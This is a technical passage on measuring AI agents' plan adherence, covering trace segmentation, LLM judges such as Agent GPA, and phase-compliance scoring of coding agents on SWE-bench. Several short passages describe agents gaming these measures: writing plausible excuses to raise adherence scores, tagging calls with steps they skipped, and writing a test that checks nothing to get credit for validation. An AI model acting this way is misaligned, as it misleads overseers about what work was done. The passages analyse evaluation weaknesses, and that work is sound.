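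The high human agreement in OSWorld-Pro doesn't rule this out. The reviewers could not see the annotators' labels, but both groups worked from the same list of subgoals, so they may have shared a tendency to match actions to subgoals that the actions didn't serve.

A test would segment each trace several times with the plan visible and several times without it. For the blind runs, a separate matcher would link the finished groups to plan steps afterwards. Two runs of the same model will differ somewhat in any case, so the raw difference between the conditions would overstate the effect. Li and colleagues deal with a similar problem when they measure whether a planner and an actor disagree about what is on the screen, and their formula carries over:

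excess = D_between − (D_shown + D_blind) / 2

Here D_between is the average share of calls that a plan-shown run and a blind run assign to different steps, and the other two terms are the same share for pairs of runs within each condition. In a study of planners and actors, two copies of Claude Opus 5, one in each role, disagreed on 50.3% of screens. Repeated answers within the same role disagreed on about 27% of screens, so the excess across roles was about 23 percentage points.

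A large excess would show that seeing the plan changes the result, but not which condition is right, because the blind segmenter might have overlooked a real refund check. One way to find out is to add a decoy step that the agent never carried out, such as "reserve a window seat", and count how often the segmenter assigns calls to it, since any such match is false.

Blinding the segmenter also requires removing the agent's thoughts, because agents often restate their plans in them. The segmenter in HISR receives no written plan, but it sees the task and the agent's thoughts before each action. In the apple run, one of those thoughts is that the apple is dirty and needs washing. A properly blind segmenter should get only the calls and their results.

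### One call for three steps, and twelve calls for one

Suppose the travel agent writes a Python script that searches for flights, sorts them by price and removes fares that can't be refunded. It runs the script with one call, then books by card and emails the itinerary. These three calls carry out all five steps of its plan, but an alignment that pairs each call with one step matches the script to only one of its three steps and marks the other two as skipped. Coverage is therefore 3/5 and fitness is 0.75.

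Allowing one call to match several steps raises coverage to 5/5, but the matcher then has to look inside the call. It needs output showing that each part ran, not just the code, because a script can contain a refund filter and crash before reaching it. Having the script print a line after each stage may help. The matcher should also require separate evidence for every step it credits, because otherwise it could too easily match missing steps to a long script.

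Only 1.7% of actions in the OSWorld-Pro runs served more than one subgoal, but the share could be higher for agents that do more in each call. About half the actions in those runs were single clicks, and the average run had six actions for every subgoal. An agent that writes code can do far more in one call. Even on a desktop, one step of the agent loop can contain several mouse and keyboard commands. Wang and colleagues suspect that Kimi K3, which averaged only 42.2 steps per task but generated about 126,000 tokens, relies heavily on such steps.

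Now suppose that the agent carries out the other four steps with one call each, but booking by card takes twelve. Five calls fill in the form and complete the payment, and seven are failed attempts, caused by a page that times out and a rejected postcode. The same run can have very different scores:

| How calls are matched to steps | Coverage | Announced share |
|---|---|---|
| One call per step | 5/5 | 5/16 |
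| Every call aimed at the step | 5/5 | 16/16 |
| Only calls that made progress | 5/5 | 9/16 |

The first row is unfair, since it treats eleven calls as unannounced when all of them were attempts to book the flight. The choice between the other two depends on the purpose. A user who wants to know whether the agent strayed from the plan should count retries as part of the step. Someone paying for each call may care more about the seven that achieved nothing. Recording the target and the progress of each action separately, as the OSWorld-Pro annotators did, allows both counts. Only 59.8% of the actions in the OSWorld-Pro runs made progress.

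Comparing plans with one another raises the same problem. When Aghzal and colleagues compared the model's plans with expert ones, they needed a "decomposed" category for expert steps that the model had split into several. For example, the model split "Add the highest rated activity to your wish list" into one step to select the top result and another to add it. With free-text plans, 29.5% of expert steps were decomposed and only 4.2% were missing. Strict one-to-one matching could have produced false reports of extra steps for the decomposed ones.

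### Matching by action or by resulting state

A matcher can look for a call that does what the step describes, or it can check whether the state that the step should produce now exists. The two approaches often agree, but they part ways over substitutions and failures. For the step "book by card", they give these verdicts if the expected state is simply that the user has a ticket:

| What happened | By action | By resulting state |
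|---|---|---|
| The agent booked with points | Substituted | Done |
| The agent submitted the card, and the bank declined it | Done | Not done |
| The user had already bought the ticket, so the agent made no call | Skipped | Done |

Matching by state would hide the substituted step in the first row, even though a user who was saving those points would want it reported. Changing the postcondition to "a ticket exists and the card was charged" would catch the substitution. Whether a substitution counts therefore depends on how much of the method whoever writes the postcondition includes in the result.

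In the web study, a PDDL plan comes with a file listing the effects of each step, so the expected effects can at least be inspected. For a free-text plan, the prompt instructs the checker to infer the expected effects before deciding whether they have occurred. The checker could interpret "book by card" either way, and its interpretation might change from one run to the next.

OSWorld-Pro's guidelines allow a change of method but are stricter about materials. If a required file is missing, creating a substitute does not make the subgoal feasible unless it is a valid replacement, such as the same original file from another source. A written rule like this is probably the most practical approach for plans too, because it makes clear in advance which changes matter.

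Some steps, such as comparing prices or checking a refund policy, leave the booking site unchanged, so only the record of pages opened can show that they happened. The web study's checker receives both the history of actions and the current page, so it combines both approaches. I expect this combination to work best for measuring adherence if the two verdicts are reported separately. A step with the right outcome but no matching action is a likely substitution, while a step with a matching action but without the right outcome is a failed attempt.

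### Step numbers supplied by the agent

The agent could also label each call itself with a step number. This takes little extra work and settles the hard cases. The agent would tag the Python script 1, 2 and 3, tag all twelve booking calls 4, and could tag any call outside the plan 0. It also has information about the purpose of a call that an outside observer lacks. For example, it may have opened the fare page to read the refund terms.

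But a tag is only the agent's claim about what a call was for, like a "completed" mark on its to-do list. An agent that skips the refund check can still tag a call that compares prices as step 3. A careless agent might keep using the same number after it has moved on to another step.

The planner and actor studied by Li and colleagues come close to this arrangement. Every action runs under an active subgoal, and the actor reports whether it is still working on that subgoal or has achieved it. A language-model judge then decided whether the actor had really pursued the assigned subgoal in each segment. In two puzzle environments, with GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles, the judge found that it had in 80.1% of segments when the agents saw images, but in only 59.3% when they received the state as text, even though the success rate was higher with text (85.7%) than with images (71.8%). With Claude Opus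 5 in both roles, the share of segments was above 95% in either format. The judge may have made errors, but subgoal labels that are accurate for one model clearly can't be assumed to be accurate for another.

Tags can be checked like any other segmentation. A person or a second model assigns a sample of calls to steps without seeing the tags, and kappa measures how well these assignments agree with the tags. Software can catch the most obvious errors, such as an "email the itinerary" tag on a call to a flight search. A postcondition check catches cases where the agent tags its calls correctly but never finishes the step.

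Asking for tags may also change the behaviour being measured. An agent that has to name a step before every call is constantly reminded of its plan, and might follow it more closely than it otherwise would. Researchers could measure this effect by running the same tasks with and without tags and segmenting both sets of traces by another method.

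## A language-model judge of plan adherence: Agent GPA

An evaluator can give the plan and the trace to a language model and ask for a score, instead of grouping calls, matching them to steps and counting the mismatches separately. Agent GPA (Goal-Plan-Action) is a set of prompts for doing this, developed at the data company Snowflake with a co-author at Stanford. The first version (Jia et al., October 2025) had five metrics, and the March 2026 revision added two more, for choosing and calling tools. Each metric has its own judge prompt, and most of the experiments ran these prompts on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

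### Preparing the trace and finding the plan

Raw traces are often too long for a judge to read, because each recorded prompt repeats the whole conversation so far. Jia and colleagues go through the trace one span (a recorded operation, such as a model call or tool call) at a time. They keep the system instructions and each new message, and delete the repeats.

The judge then has to find the plan. It starts by looking for sections labelled as a plan, and treats the first as the original and any later ones as replans. If there are none, it may infer a plan from the agent's thinking or a to-do list. If that fails too, it must answer "I cannot find a plan."

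The prompt forbids the judge from using the execution to fill gaps in the plan. Without this rule the measure would be circular, because a judge that saw a calendar lookup could assume the agent had planned it, and the plan would automatically match the trace. Letting the judge use the agent's thinking weakens the rule somewhat. Agents often write something like "next I'll read the calendar" just before the call, and if that sentence is treated as part of the plan, the call counts as planned.

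### The 0 to 3 scale

To score 3, an agent must complete every step in order, or explicitly justify any departure by an unforeseen external cause. An agent scores 1 or 2 if it completed most steps and its departures were minor and have a plausible explanation. It scores 0 if it omitted, reordered or replaced several steps and made no real attempt to explain why. The prompt doesn't distinguish a 1 from a 2. Jia and colleagues left this vague on purpose, and they merge the two scores for their main comparison with human scores.

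Under these criteria, the travel booking from the first section could get a middle score or a 0. The agent completed three of five steps, skipped the refund check and paid with points instead of a card. "Most steps" fits the middle scores, but "multiple steps omitted or replaced" fits a 0. If the agent had written that the card was declined before it paid with points, coverage would still be 3/5, but the judge could excuse the substitution and would probably give a middle score. The score therefore depends partly on how well the agent explains itself. Many users would want that, but an agent could also raise its score by writing plausible excuses.

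Unannounced calls matter less. The prompt mentions new actions only in its description of a score of 0, as something the agent failed to explain, so the calendar lookup alone would probably not lower the score.

When the agent replans, the judge compares the execution with the original plan up to the first replan, then with each revised plan up to the next one. This matters a great deal in the main test because the agent's search component revises its plan after at most four tool calls. If the agent drops a step in a revision, the judge no longer counts that step as skipped. Only the plan quality judge assesses whether the revision was justified.

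The prompt also contains failures that human annotators had marked. In one, the first step of the agent's plan was to have a search agent find the 85-page version of a 2023 report by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. The agent instead called a file-reading tool with the path "2023_IPCC_report_85.pdf", although it had not found such a file. Aligning tool names would reveal the missing search, but a judge must also read the arguments to notice that the agent had apparently guessed the file name.

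### Substituted tools and calls never made

Jia and colleagues also produced a longer adherence prompt with GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt using feedback on its mistakes. This version has rules for two distinctions that the handwritten prompt leaves to the judge.

One distinction is between substituting a tool and omitting it. If the plan names a tool for finding archived web pages and the agent uses an ordinary web search, that is a substitution, because the agent attempted the step by another method. If the agent uses neither that tool nor an alternative, that is an omission. Under the prompt, a step still counts as complete only if the agent used the exact tool in the plan, so the judge should label a substitution differently from an omission but not give it full credit.

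The other distinction is between preparing a call and making it. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that said in its thought that it would call its search agent, but its code only printed the search task. A matcher that compares texts could easily mistake the printed task for a search. The optimised prompt requires the judge to check that the agent called the tool, that the tool returned output and that the agent used that output.

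According to the optimised prompt, preparing tool calls without making them is the "primary cause" of adherence failures. This is probably because GEPA learned from traces in which the agent acted by writing Python code. The mistake should be rarer in agents that send tool calls through a separate structured channel. Jia and colleagues report that the optimised prompts matched or beat the handwritten ones on recall across six metrics. Their comparison did not cover precision, and a longer list of things to look for could also produce more false alarms.

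### Results on the TRAIL/GAIA test set

The main validation used the handwritten adherence prompt on traces from TRAIL, a collection of 148 agent runs in which four annotators with software experience marked the errors. Of these runs, 117 come from GAIA, a benchmark of real-world questions that require reasoning and web browsing. The agent was Hugging Face's Open Deep Research, running on OpenAI's o3-mini.

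Jia and colleagues developed their prompts on half of the GAIA traces and tested them on the other half, which had 59 traces and 281 annotated errors. Two people assigned each error to one or more metrics according to its root cause, and a third checked the assignments. They classed 65 of the 281 as adherence errors.

Three people then read the judges' output and decided which errors each judge had identified. The adherence judge had a recall of 0.892, a precision of 0.523 and an accuracy of 0.787. From these we can recover the counts. The judge caught 58 of the 65 adherence errors, and if those made up 52.3% of its flags, it raised 111 flags, 53 of them false. The separate figures for low-, medium- and high-impact errors give the same totals:

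| Impact of error | Adherence errors | Caught | Missed | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Medium | 11 | 10 | 1 | 29 |
| High | 52 | 48 | 4 | 16 |
| All | 65 | 58 | 7 | 53 |

An accuracy of 0.787 requires that the judge correctly left 163 errors unflagged, and 58 + 7 + 53 + 163 is exactly 281. Each false flag is therefore a real, annotated error that the adherence judge reported but that people had assigned only to other metrics. The calculation excludes any complaint by the judge about something the annotators had never marked.

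Jia and colleagues instead attribute the low precision to the small number of adherence errors and to gaps in the TRAIL annotations. Their manual review found that the judges had caught real errors the annotators missed. They write that these count as false positives, so the true precision is probably higher. But errors outside the 281 can't be among the 53. A small sample makes the precision uncertain but doesn't explain why it is low, and precision was almost as low on the development half (0.549).

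A more likely explanation is that one event can fit several metrics. Guessing the name of the IPCC file was a departure from the plan, but it was also a poor choice of tool and an unsupported assumption. The annotators assigned each error to about two metrics on average, and the judge may have counted more errors as adherence failures than they did. Some of the 53 could then be real departures, but a user would have to check each one.

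A judge that never flagged anything would have almost the same accuracy, because it would classify 216 of the 281 errors (77%) correctly. Cohen's kappa for the adherence judge works out to about 0.52.

A judge's measured recall depends on who decides whether it has identified an error. For later experiments, Jia and colleagues gave this task to another language model, which was stricter than people. With identical prompts, the tool-calling judge's recall was 96.9% when people decided and 78.6% when the model did. The adherence judge's recall of 0.892 comes from human review, so a stricter reviewer might lower it.

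The judge did much better at scoring whole runs. With scores of 1 and 2 merged, it matched human scores on 86.4% of the test traces (51 of 59), and its scores on the original scale correlated with human scores at 0.917. It can do this despite a precision of 0.523 because a run with several errors may deserve a low adherence score even if the judge has misclassified some of them. The score therefore looks good enough for ranking runs of this agent, but the list of departures behind it needs checking.

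A more widely quoted figure for Agent GPA is 95%, which Sinha and Reini cite in *Agent Trace Evaluation with TruLens Scorers in MLflow* when they introduce the judges to users of MLflow, a platform for tracking machine-learning work. The whole set of judges identified 267 of the 281 errors of every kind, or 95%, while a single general-purpose prompt identified about 55%. The adherence judge alone reported 111 of the 281, or 40%, including its false flags.

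### Other rubrics

MLflow runs the Agent GPA judges through TruLens, an open-source evaluation library. In Sinha and Reini's example, an agent should search for flights, check hotels and then book both, but it books the flight before checking any hotels. It also repeats the flight search and makes one hotel booking call without a hotel number. Only the early flight booking counts against adherence. The repeated search falls under the efficiency judge, and the faulty call under the tool-calling judge. By default, the scorer uses a threshold to convert its score to a yes or no, so users who want to see small changes in adherence need to record the underlying score too.

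The default judge in TruLens differs somewhat from the one Jia and colleagues validated. Its rubrics contain only the general criteria, while the validated prompts also included a description of the agent and examples from its traces. Those additions raised the recall of the logical consistency judge from 57.9% to 83.6%. Sinha and Reini's sample code also runs the judge on GPT-5.2 rather than Claude Sonnet 4.

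Another open-source library has a metric of the same name. In the default mode that DeepEval's *Plan Adherence* describes, a language model extracts the task and the plan from the trace, then scores the match between 0 and 1. A newer mode uses a different kind of model, called Jev, to answer three questions:

- Did the agent carry out every planned step in order? (half of the score)
- Did it take any major action outside the plan? (a quarter)
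- How strictly did it follow the plan, on a five-level scale? (a quarter)

The first two questions resemble coverage and the announced share, but each is scored either 0 or 1. Suppose the travel agent had skipped only the refund check and made no extra calls. It would get 0 for the first question, the same as if it had skipped all five steps, and 1 for the second. If "strong adherence" on the third is worth 0.75, the total is (2 × 0 + 1 + 0.75) / 4, or about 0.44, which is below the default pass mark of 0.5.

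*PilotRL* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge to train agents. DeepSeek-V3 compares each action with the current step of the plan and gives 2 points for full compliance, 1 for partial compliance and 0 for none. If a step suggests several tools, using at least one can earn 1 point. An agent told to check the refund policy with two tools would get half the reward for using one, whereas under Agent GPA's prompt, incomplete execution is a failure of adherence. PilotRL also gives 0 for garbled text and formatting errors, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the agent failed to follow the plan.

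DeepSeek-V3 also writes the plans in this stage of training and revises them after every action, so the reward measures how closely the agent follows another model's changing plan. Skipping this stage lowered the average benchmark score by 4.2%, but the stage also rewarded correct formatting and task success, so adherence may not explain the whole difference. People agreed with about 98% of the 540 DeepSeek-V3 judgements they checked. That figure covers the judge's work on six benchmarks, with no separate result for adherence.

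### When the agent states no plan

Jia and colleagues scored adherence on only one of their three datasets. They did not score it on the 31 software-engineering traces in TRAIL, which come from a coding agent that wrote no explicit plan. The adherence prompt would have let the judge infer a plan from that agent's thoughts, but leaving the metric out was probably the better choice. They also did not score it on 17 traces from Snowflake's own data-analysis agent, because the traces did not include the agent's planning steps at the time and the main aim was to check its database queries. The evidence for the adherence judge therefore comes from a single agent, even though the paper tests other Agent GPA judges on all three datasets.

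Some tools give a perfect score of 1 when they find no plan. DeepEval does this, and according to its documentation, an unexpected perfect score usually means the trace doesn't include the agent's reasoning. The judge prompt in Nous, a library for the Rust programming language, also awards 1.0 for "benefit of the doubt".

This default can reverse a comparison. Suppose an agent states a plan in 40 of 100 runs and averages 0.6 in those. The other 60 runs each get the default score of 1, so its overall average is 0.84. A new version states a plan in 90 runs and follows it better, averaging 0.7, but its overall average drops to 0.73. A developer who went by the overall average would keep the version that states plans less often and follows them less closely. The default rewards agents for not stating a plan, much as other scores can reward vague plans.

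Scoring adherence as 0 when there is no plan would be no better, since an agent can't depart from a plan it never made. The version of the Agent GPA plan quality prompt that Jia and colleagues optimised for consistency gives 0 in this case, which is defensible for quality but would be wrong for adherence. It would be more sensible to leave the adherence score blank and report how many runs contained a plan. Nous already returns no score when it receives no agent messages, so doing the same for messages without a plan would be a small change.

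### Cost and repeatability

A single adherence judge seems to cost little compared with the agent, although a common objection to language-model judges is that they are expensive and give a different answer each time. An agent that makes 100 calls rereads its growing history on each call, for a total of roughly 50 times the final length of the trace, while the judge reads a shortened trace once. Caching narrows the gap, but one reading should still add little to the cost if the two models have similar prices.

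Running many judges or optimising prompts raises costs. Six judges run five times each must read every trace a total of 30 times. Jia and colleagues used a second optimiser, OpenEvolve, to make some prompts more consistent. It scored each candidate prompt by running it five times on 15 traces, so 50 rounds could take 3,750 readings for one metric.

The adherence judge was fairly repeatable. Over five runs on each test trace, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.827, and the scores for a trace had an average standard deviation of 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a quarter of a point on the 0 to 3 scale. The table sets repeatability beside agreement with people for all six judges:

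| Judge | Alpha across repeated runs | Three-level agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Execution efficiency | 0.934 | 35.6% |
| Tool selection | 0.907 | 86.8% |
| Tool calling | 0.878 | 72.5% |
| Plan adherence | 0.827 | 86.4% |
| Logical consistency | 0.732 | 88.1% |
| Plan quality | 0.628 | 69.5% |

The efficiency judge's scores were the most repeatable but agreed least with people's. Jia and colleagues suspect that this judge lowers a run's score for errors that have little to do with efficiency, and it evidently does so consistently.

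OpenEvolve raised the plan quality judge's alpha from 0.628 to 0.814. It optimized for a low spread of scores, with a penalty for drifting from the original prompt's average scores. This objective did not use human scores.

Changing the model behind a judge can affect its results more than repeating a run. The logical consistency judge agreed with people on 76% of the 17 Snowflake traces when it used Claude Sonnet 4, but on only 29% when it used Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4.1. These models are all old, and newer ones are probably better judges. But a team that changes its judge model should still rescore some old traces before concluding that adherence has changed.

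### Longer traces and other agents

TRAIL's traces average only about 13 spans, while a current coding agent may make hundreds of calls for one request. Tests suggest that judges get worse as traces get longer. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models labelled the steps of tool-using agents as correct or incorrect. On the longest quarter of the traces, their accuracy fell by 4 to 13 percentage points, and accuracy at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22. The drop was generally smaller for the leading models than for small open ones. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a similar decline when models look for the one error that caused a run to fail.

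These tests measure error detection in general, but judgments of adherence could suffer for the same reason. A judge can't call a step skipped until it has read to the end of the trace, because the agent may return to the step later. *TRAJDEBUG* closely examined 50 failed runs, in which the agents repaired 205 of their own errors before the end. A judge that loses track of a long trace could miss a late repair and report the step as skipped.

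High recall can also be misleading if nobody checks how often the judge flags faultless runs. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged. It saw the same input with and without the fault, so it was flagging correct runs just as often. When the prompt told the same model to check each step, it caught every fault of those four kinds and flagged none of 100 correct runs. This is encouraging for step-by-step prompts such as Agent GPA's, though a scripted support desk is much tidier than open web research.

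Mohammadi recommends subtracting the flag rate on correct runs from the recall. The TRAIL data has no matching set of correct runs, but a rough equivalent is the rate at which the adherence judge flagged errors of other kinds, 53 of 216, or 25%. Subtracting that from the recall of 89% leaves about 65 percentage points. The judge can clearly tell adherence errors from other errors, though less well than the recall alone suggests.

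Error rates measured on one agent may not hold for another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that they can depend on the traces a judge reads, so that in general they can't be carried over. This matters to anyone who wants to correct a judge's count. If a judge catches a share r of real departures and wrongly flags a share f of everything else, and it flags a share q overall, the true share of departures is:

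p = (q − f) / (r − f)

In the TRAIL/GAIA figures, r is 0.892 and f is 0.245. If the judge flags 39.5% of errors, the implied true share is therefore 23%, or 65 of 281. If f were 0.35 for a different agent, the implied share would be 8%. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* proposes that people check a random sample of the new agent's traces, and that evaluators report a range instead of a single corrected figure where the calibration data doesn't cover that agent. The paper does not test this procedure on real agent evaluations with live judges.

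## Scoring coding agents by phases of work

Researchers can score coding agents without a language-model judge by using fixed rules to sort the agents' commands into phases. Liu and colleagues did this for 21,120 runs in *From Plan to Action*. The method costs almost nothing and always gives the same trace the same score.

### SWE-bench and the plan in the prompt

The runs came from SWE-agent, an open-source program that lets a language model search, edit and test a code repository. Its developers, not the agent, wrote the plan in the system prompt. The four phases are navigating (N), reproducing the bug with a new test (R), patching (P) and validating (V), in which the agent runs the reproduction test and writes further tests.

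The bugs came from *SWE-bench* (2023), a widely used benchmark of 2,294 problems from 12 Python repositories on GitHub. The agent receives a description of a problem and the code as it was before the fix. Hidden tests check that the bug is gone and everything else still works. When the benchmark came out, the best model solved 1.96% of the problems.

Most of the study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that software engineers selected in 2024 to exclude unfair tests and vague descriptions, though some remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve reliably, 59.4% of which had serious flaws. In a separate test, every frontier model could recall the original fix or details of the problem description for some tasks. Both findings matter for measuring compliance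 because a correct patch can count as a failure, and a model that remembers the fix has little reason to reproduce the bug first.

### From commands to phases

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, developed the rules for assigning commands to phases. Two of the researchers and GPT-5 independently labelled each kind of action with the phases it could belong to, and the researchers settled any disagreements. Some actions belong to only one phase, but many are ambiguous. The command `cat`, for example, can display a source file or write a new test. For ambiguous actions, the rules consider whether the file is a test and whether the agent has already edited the source code:

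| Action | Before the first patch | After the first patch |
|---|---|---|
| Create or edit a source file | Patching | Patching |
| Create or edit a test file | Localization | Validation |
| View or search a source file | Localization | Localization |
| View or search a test file | Localization | Validation |
| Run Python or a test | Localization | Validation |

*From Plan to Action* divides localization into navigation and reproduction. It also has a separate label for regression testing, which here means running the tests already in the repository. The standard plan does not include this step. In a check of 320 actions, agreement on the labels was almost perfect (Fleiss' kappa of 0.99).

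Labels can be consistent but still wrong about an action's purpose. Suppose an agent that is still looking for the bug adds a temporary print statement to the source code and then runs the tests. The rules in the table label the edit as a patch and the test run as validation, although both were part of the search for the bug.

After labelling the actions, the program writes the run as a string of letters and merges repeated letters. One successful run of nine steps becomes NR₂PV₃PV, meaning one navigation step, two reproduction steps, a patch, three validation steps, a second patch and a final validation step.

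### The four formulas

For a plan with m phases, the study calculates:

- phase compliance = (planned phases that occur at least once) / m
- order compliance = (length of the longest increasing subsequence of the phases' first occurrences) / m
- phase fidelity = m / (m + kinds of phase outside the plan)
- plan compliance = (phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)^(1/3)

Phase compliance is coverage measured in phases, and order compliance is a kind of order score. The last formula is a geometric mean, so a low value on one measure lowers the total more than it would in an ordinary average. The run NR₂PV₃PV scores 1 on every measure because only the first occurrence of each phase counts and an agent may return to a phase.

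In another run, the agent wrote a reproduction test before navigating the code. N, R, P and V first occurred at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence has three steps (1, 8, 10), so order compliance is 3/4. All four phases occurred and no others did, so plan compliance is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91. In a third run, the agent found the relevant code, patched it and submitted. Its phase compliance and order compliance are both 0.5 and its phase fidelity is 1, so its plan compliance is about 0.63. Neither of these runs fixed the bug.

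Skipping a phase lowers the score twice, because the phase counts as both missing and out of order. Skipping one of four phases gives a score of 0.83, while doing it at the wrong time gives 0.91. The standard alignment method from process mining instead penalizes a misplaced step more than a skipped one, because it counts a misplaced step as two moves and a skipped step as one.

The formulas also ignore how much work an agent does in each phase. Phase fidelity counts distinct phases, so an agent that runs one unannounced regression test gets the same 4/5 as an agent that runs forty. One trivial test after the patch is enough for validation to count as done.

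An agent loses the most credit when it substitutes one phase for another. For example, if it checks its patch with the repository's existing tests instead of writing or rerunning its own, it loses credit for skipping validation and again for adding regression testing, so its total falls to 0.77. Many developers would consider running the existing tests a good way to validate a patch.

### Scores for four models

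Liu and colleagues ran SWE-agent with four models. The table shows their results under the standard plan, excluding three very hard problems that no model solved. The p-value is the probability of a difference between solved and unsolved runs at least as large as the one observed if compliance and success were unrelated.

| Model | Problems solved | Compliance, solved runs | Compliance, unsolved runs | p-value |
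|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.00001 |
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.285 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.032 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

Devstral-small went through all four phases in order in nearly every run and lost marks mainly for regression testing. The other three models often skipped reproduction. GPT-5 mini had the lowest compliance in solved runs, yet it solved far more problems than either DeepSeek model, so compliance is a poor guide to which model is better.

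Among runs by the same model, solved runs were significantly more compliant than unsolved ones for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not for the other two models. The significant differences are only 0.02 and 0.04, and the result for DeepSeek-R1 would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four models.

For GPT-5 mini, the relation was slightly reversed. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model adapting to the problem. They say it skips reproduction when the bug is easy to find and follows the plan more closely when it is hard. Their figures support this only for solved runs, where average compliance rises from 0.75 on easy problems to 0.83 on hard ones. In unsolved runs, it falls from 0.81 to 0.68. The overall average hides the fact that, on hard problems, solved runs were clearly more compliant than unsolved ones.

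Chance also affects which problems an agent solves. When the researchers ran the standard plan three times, GPT-5 mini had the same outcome each time on 401 of the 500 problems, and DeepSeek-R1 on 287. They therefore repeated their comparisons using only the problems with stable outcomes and found almost the same compliance scores.

### Removing, adding and reordering phases

The study's eight plan settings were the standard plan, no plan, and six variations. Two variations removed a phase, two added phases, one changed the order, and one repeated the standard plan during the run.

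Removing reproduction from the plan lowered every model's success rate. Removing validation hurt GPT-5 mini badly, because it relied on tests to catch and correct wrong patches, but had little effect on DeepSeek-V3. Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. DeepSeek-R1's results are weak evidence for this. Without the reproduction phase, it wrote tool calls as plain text instead of in the required format on 349 problems, and the program eventually ended many of those runs. The broken tool calls probably explain its low scores better than a failure to follow the plan does.

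Shortening the plan also makes each unplanned kind of phase lower the fidelity score more. With three phases in the plan instead of four, one extra kind lowers the score by a quarter instead of a fifth. When the researchers removed reproduction from the plan, GPT-5 mini's phase fidelity in solved runs fell from 0.82 to 0.76, which they attribute to its habit of reproducing bugs anyway. But its fidelity would still have dropped to about 0.78 if it had run regression tests as often as before and never reproduced a bug. Devstral-small's fell to 0.53, too low to explain this way, so it clearly carried on with work that the plan no longer mentioned.

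One of the longer plans added regression tests at the start and end. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small already ran such tests, which had previously lowered their scores. The tests now counted as following the plan, so both models' fidelity rose to 1, though their success rates dropped slightly. DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer problems, and its phase compliance in solved runs fell from 0.79 to 0.56. The researchers suspect that long test output early in the run made it less likely to follow the rest of the plan. The other longer plan added a summary of changes at the end, which made little difference except to DeepSeek-R1, whose tool calls failed on 413 problems.

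The reordered plan put patching the code before writing a reproduction test. DeepSeek-V3 solved 196 problems with this plan, up from 191, but the gain disappeared on the problems with stable outcomes. Devstral-small kept reproducing bugs first, and its order compliance fell to 0.75 in solved runs. The researchers take this as a sign that agents override a poor order.

The labelling rules could distort this result. If they count any test written after the first patch as validation, as the 2025 rules do, nothing after that patch can be labelled as reproduction. An agent that followed the new order would then appear to have skipped reproduction.

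The last variation repeated the standard plan in the prompt every five steps, in case the agent was forgetting it as the run went on. Success rates improved for all four models, including on problems with stable outcomes. DeepSeek-V3's compliance rose by only 0.02. Liu and colleagues describe compliance as similar for the other models, but in DeepSeek-R1's unsolved runs it fell from 0.72 to 0.42. Higher compliance, as these formulas measure it, therefore can't fully explain the benefit of reminders.

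### Harder problems and newer models

To see whether memorised fixes explained their findings, the researchers repeated the experiments on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark designed to overlap less with training data. They kept the 31 of its 266 Python problems that at least one of the four models had solved under the standard plan. Compliance was 13% lower on average than on SWE-bench Verified. The DeepSeek models often kept navigating and patching without reaching validation.

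Part of this drop may come from the scoring, because agents on SWE-bench Pro tended to validate patches with existing tests, a substitution the formulas penalise heavily. The sample is also very small, and the problems differ in difficulty and in how likely the models are to have seen them. Choosing problems that had been solved under the standard plan also favours that plan in comparisons of success rates.

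OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the company's earlier recommendation to use it. The article also reports that the share of the 731 public tasks that frontier models solved rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Newer models have long since surpassed the four in the compliance study. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven current models on 100 tasks chosen to be hard for them. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 67.3% and 63.7%. The median run took between 33 and 166 steps, depending on the model. In runs that long, an agent is likely to enter each of four broad phases at least once, so phase compliance may be of little use for assessing current agents.

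### What agents do without a plan

The runs with no plan show how an agent could score well without the plan guiding it. Liu and colleagues removed the whole plan from the system prompt and told the agent only to fix the issue. Most Devstral-small runs still went through navigation, reproduction, patching and validation in that order, with some other work in between. GPT-5 mini followed much of the same workflow but usually skipped reproduction. The DeepSeek models mostly just navigated and patched.

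Devstral-small had evidently learned something close to the standard plan in training, so its compliance of 0.92 could largely reflect that training. A fairer measure of the plan's influence would score the no-plan runs against the same plan and subtract that score from the score with the plan. If an agent scored 0.92 with the plan and 0.88 without it, the plan would account for only 0.04.

A plan may still affect a model that doesn't follow it closely. All four models solved fewer problems without the plan, and DeepSeek-R1's success rate fell sharply even though it had followed the plan less closely than Devstral-small. The researchers suggest that a plan can keep the model's reasoning focused even when the model skips some of the phases. However, each model also solved between 11 and 34 problems only when it had no plan, or between 4 and 16 when counting only problems with stable outcomes.

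GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less consistently when the plan left out reproduction than when they had no plan, which is the clearest sign that the plan influenced behaviour. Habit can't explain the difference, because the models and problems were the same and only the prompt had changed. A similar test for a plan that an agent wrote itself would be to delete or alter the plan before the agent carries it out.

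Liu and colleagues argue that compliance should be "a process-level signal rather than a maximized objective". An agent may have good reasons to adapt a plan, and maximizing compliance would discourage that. The formulas would also be easy to exploit as a training target, since a model could get full credit for validation by writing a test that checks nothing. The researchers suggest that when compliance is low and the departure looks harmful, the agent should be reminded of the plan or the plan should be revised.

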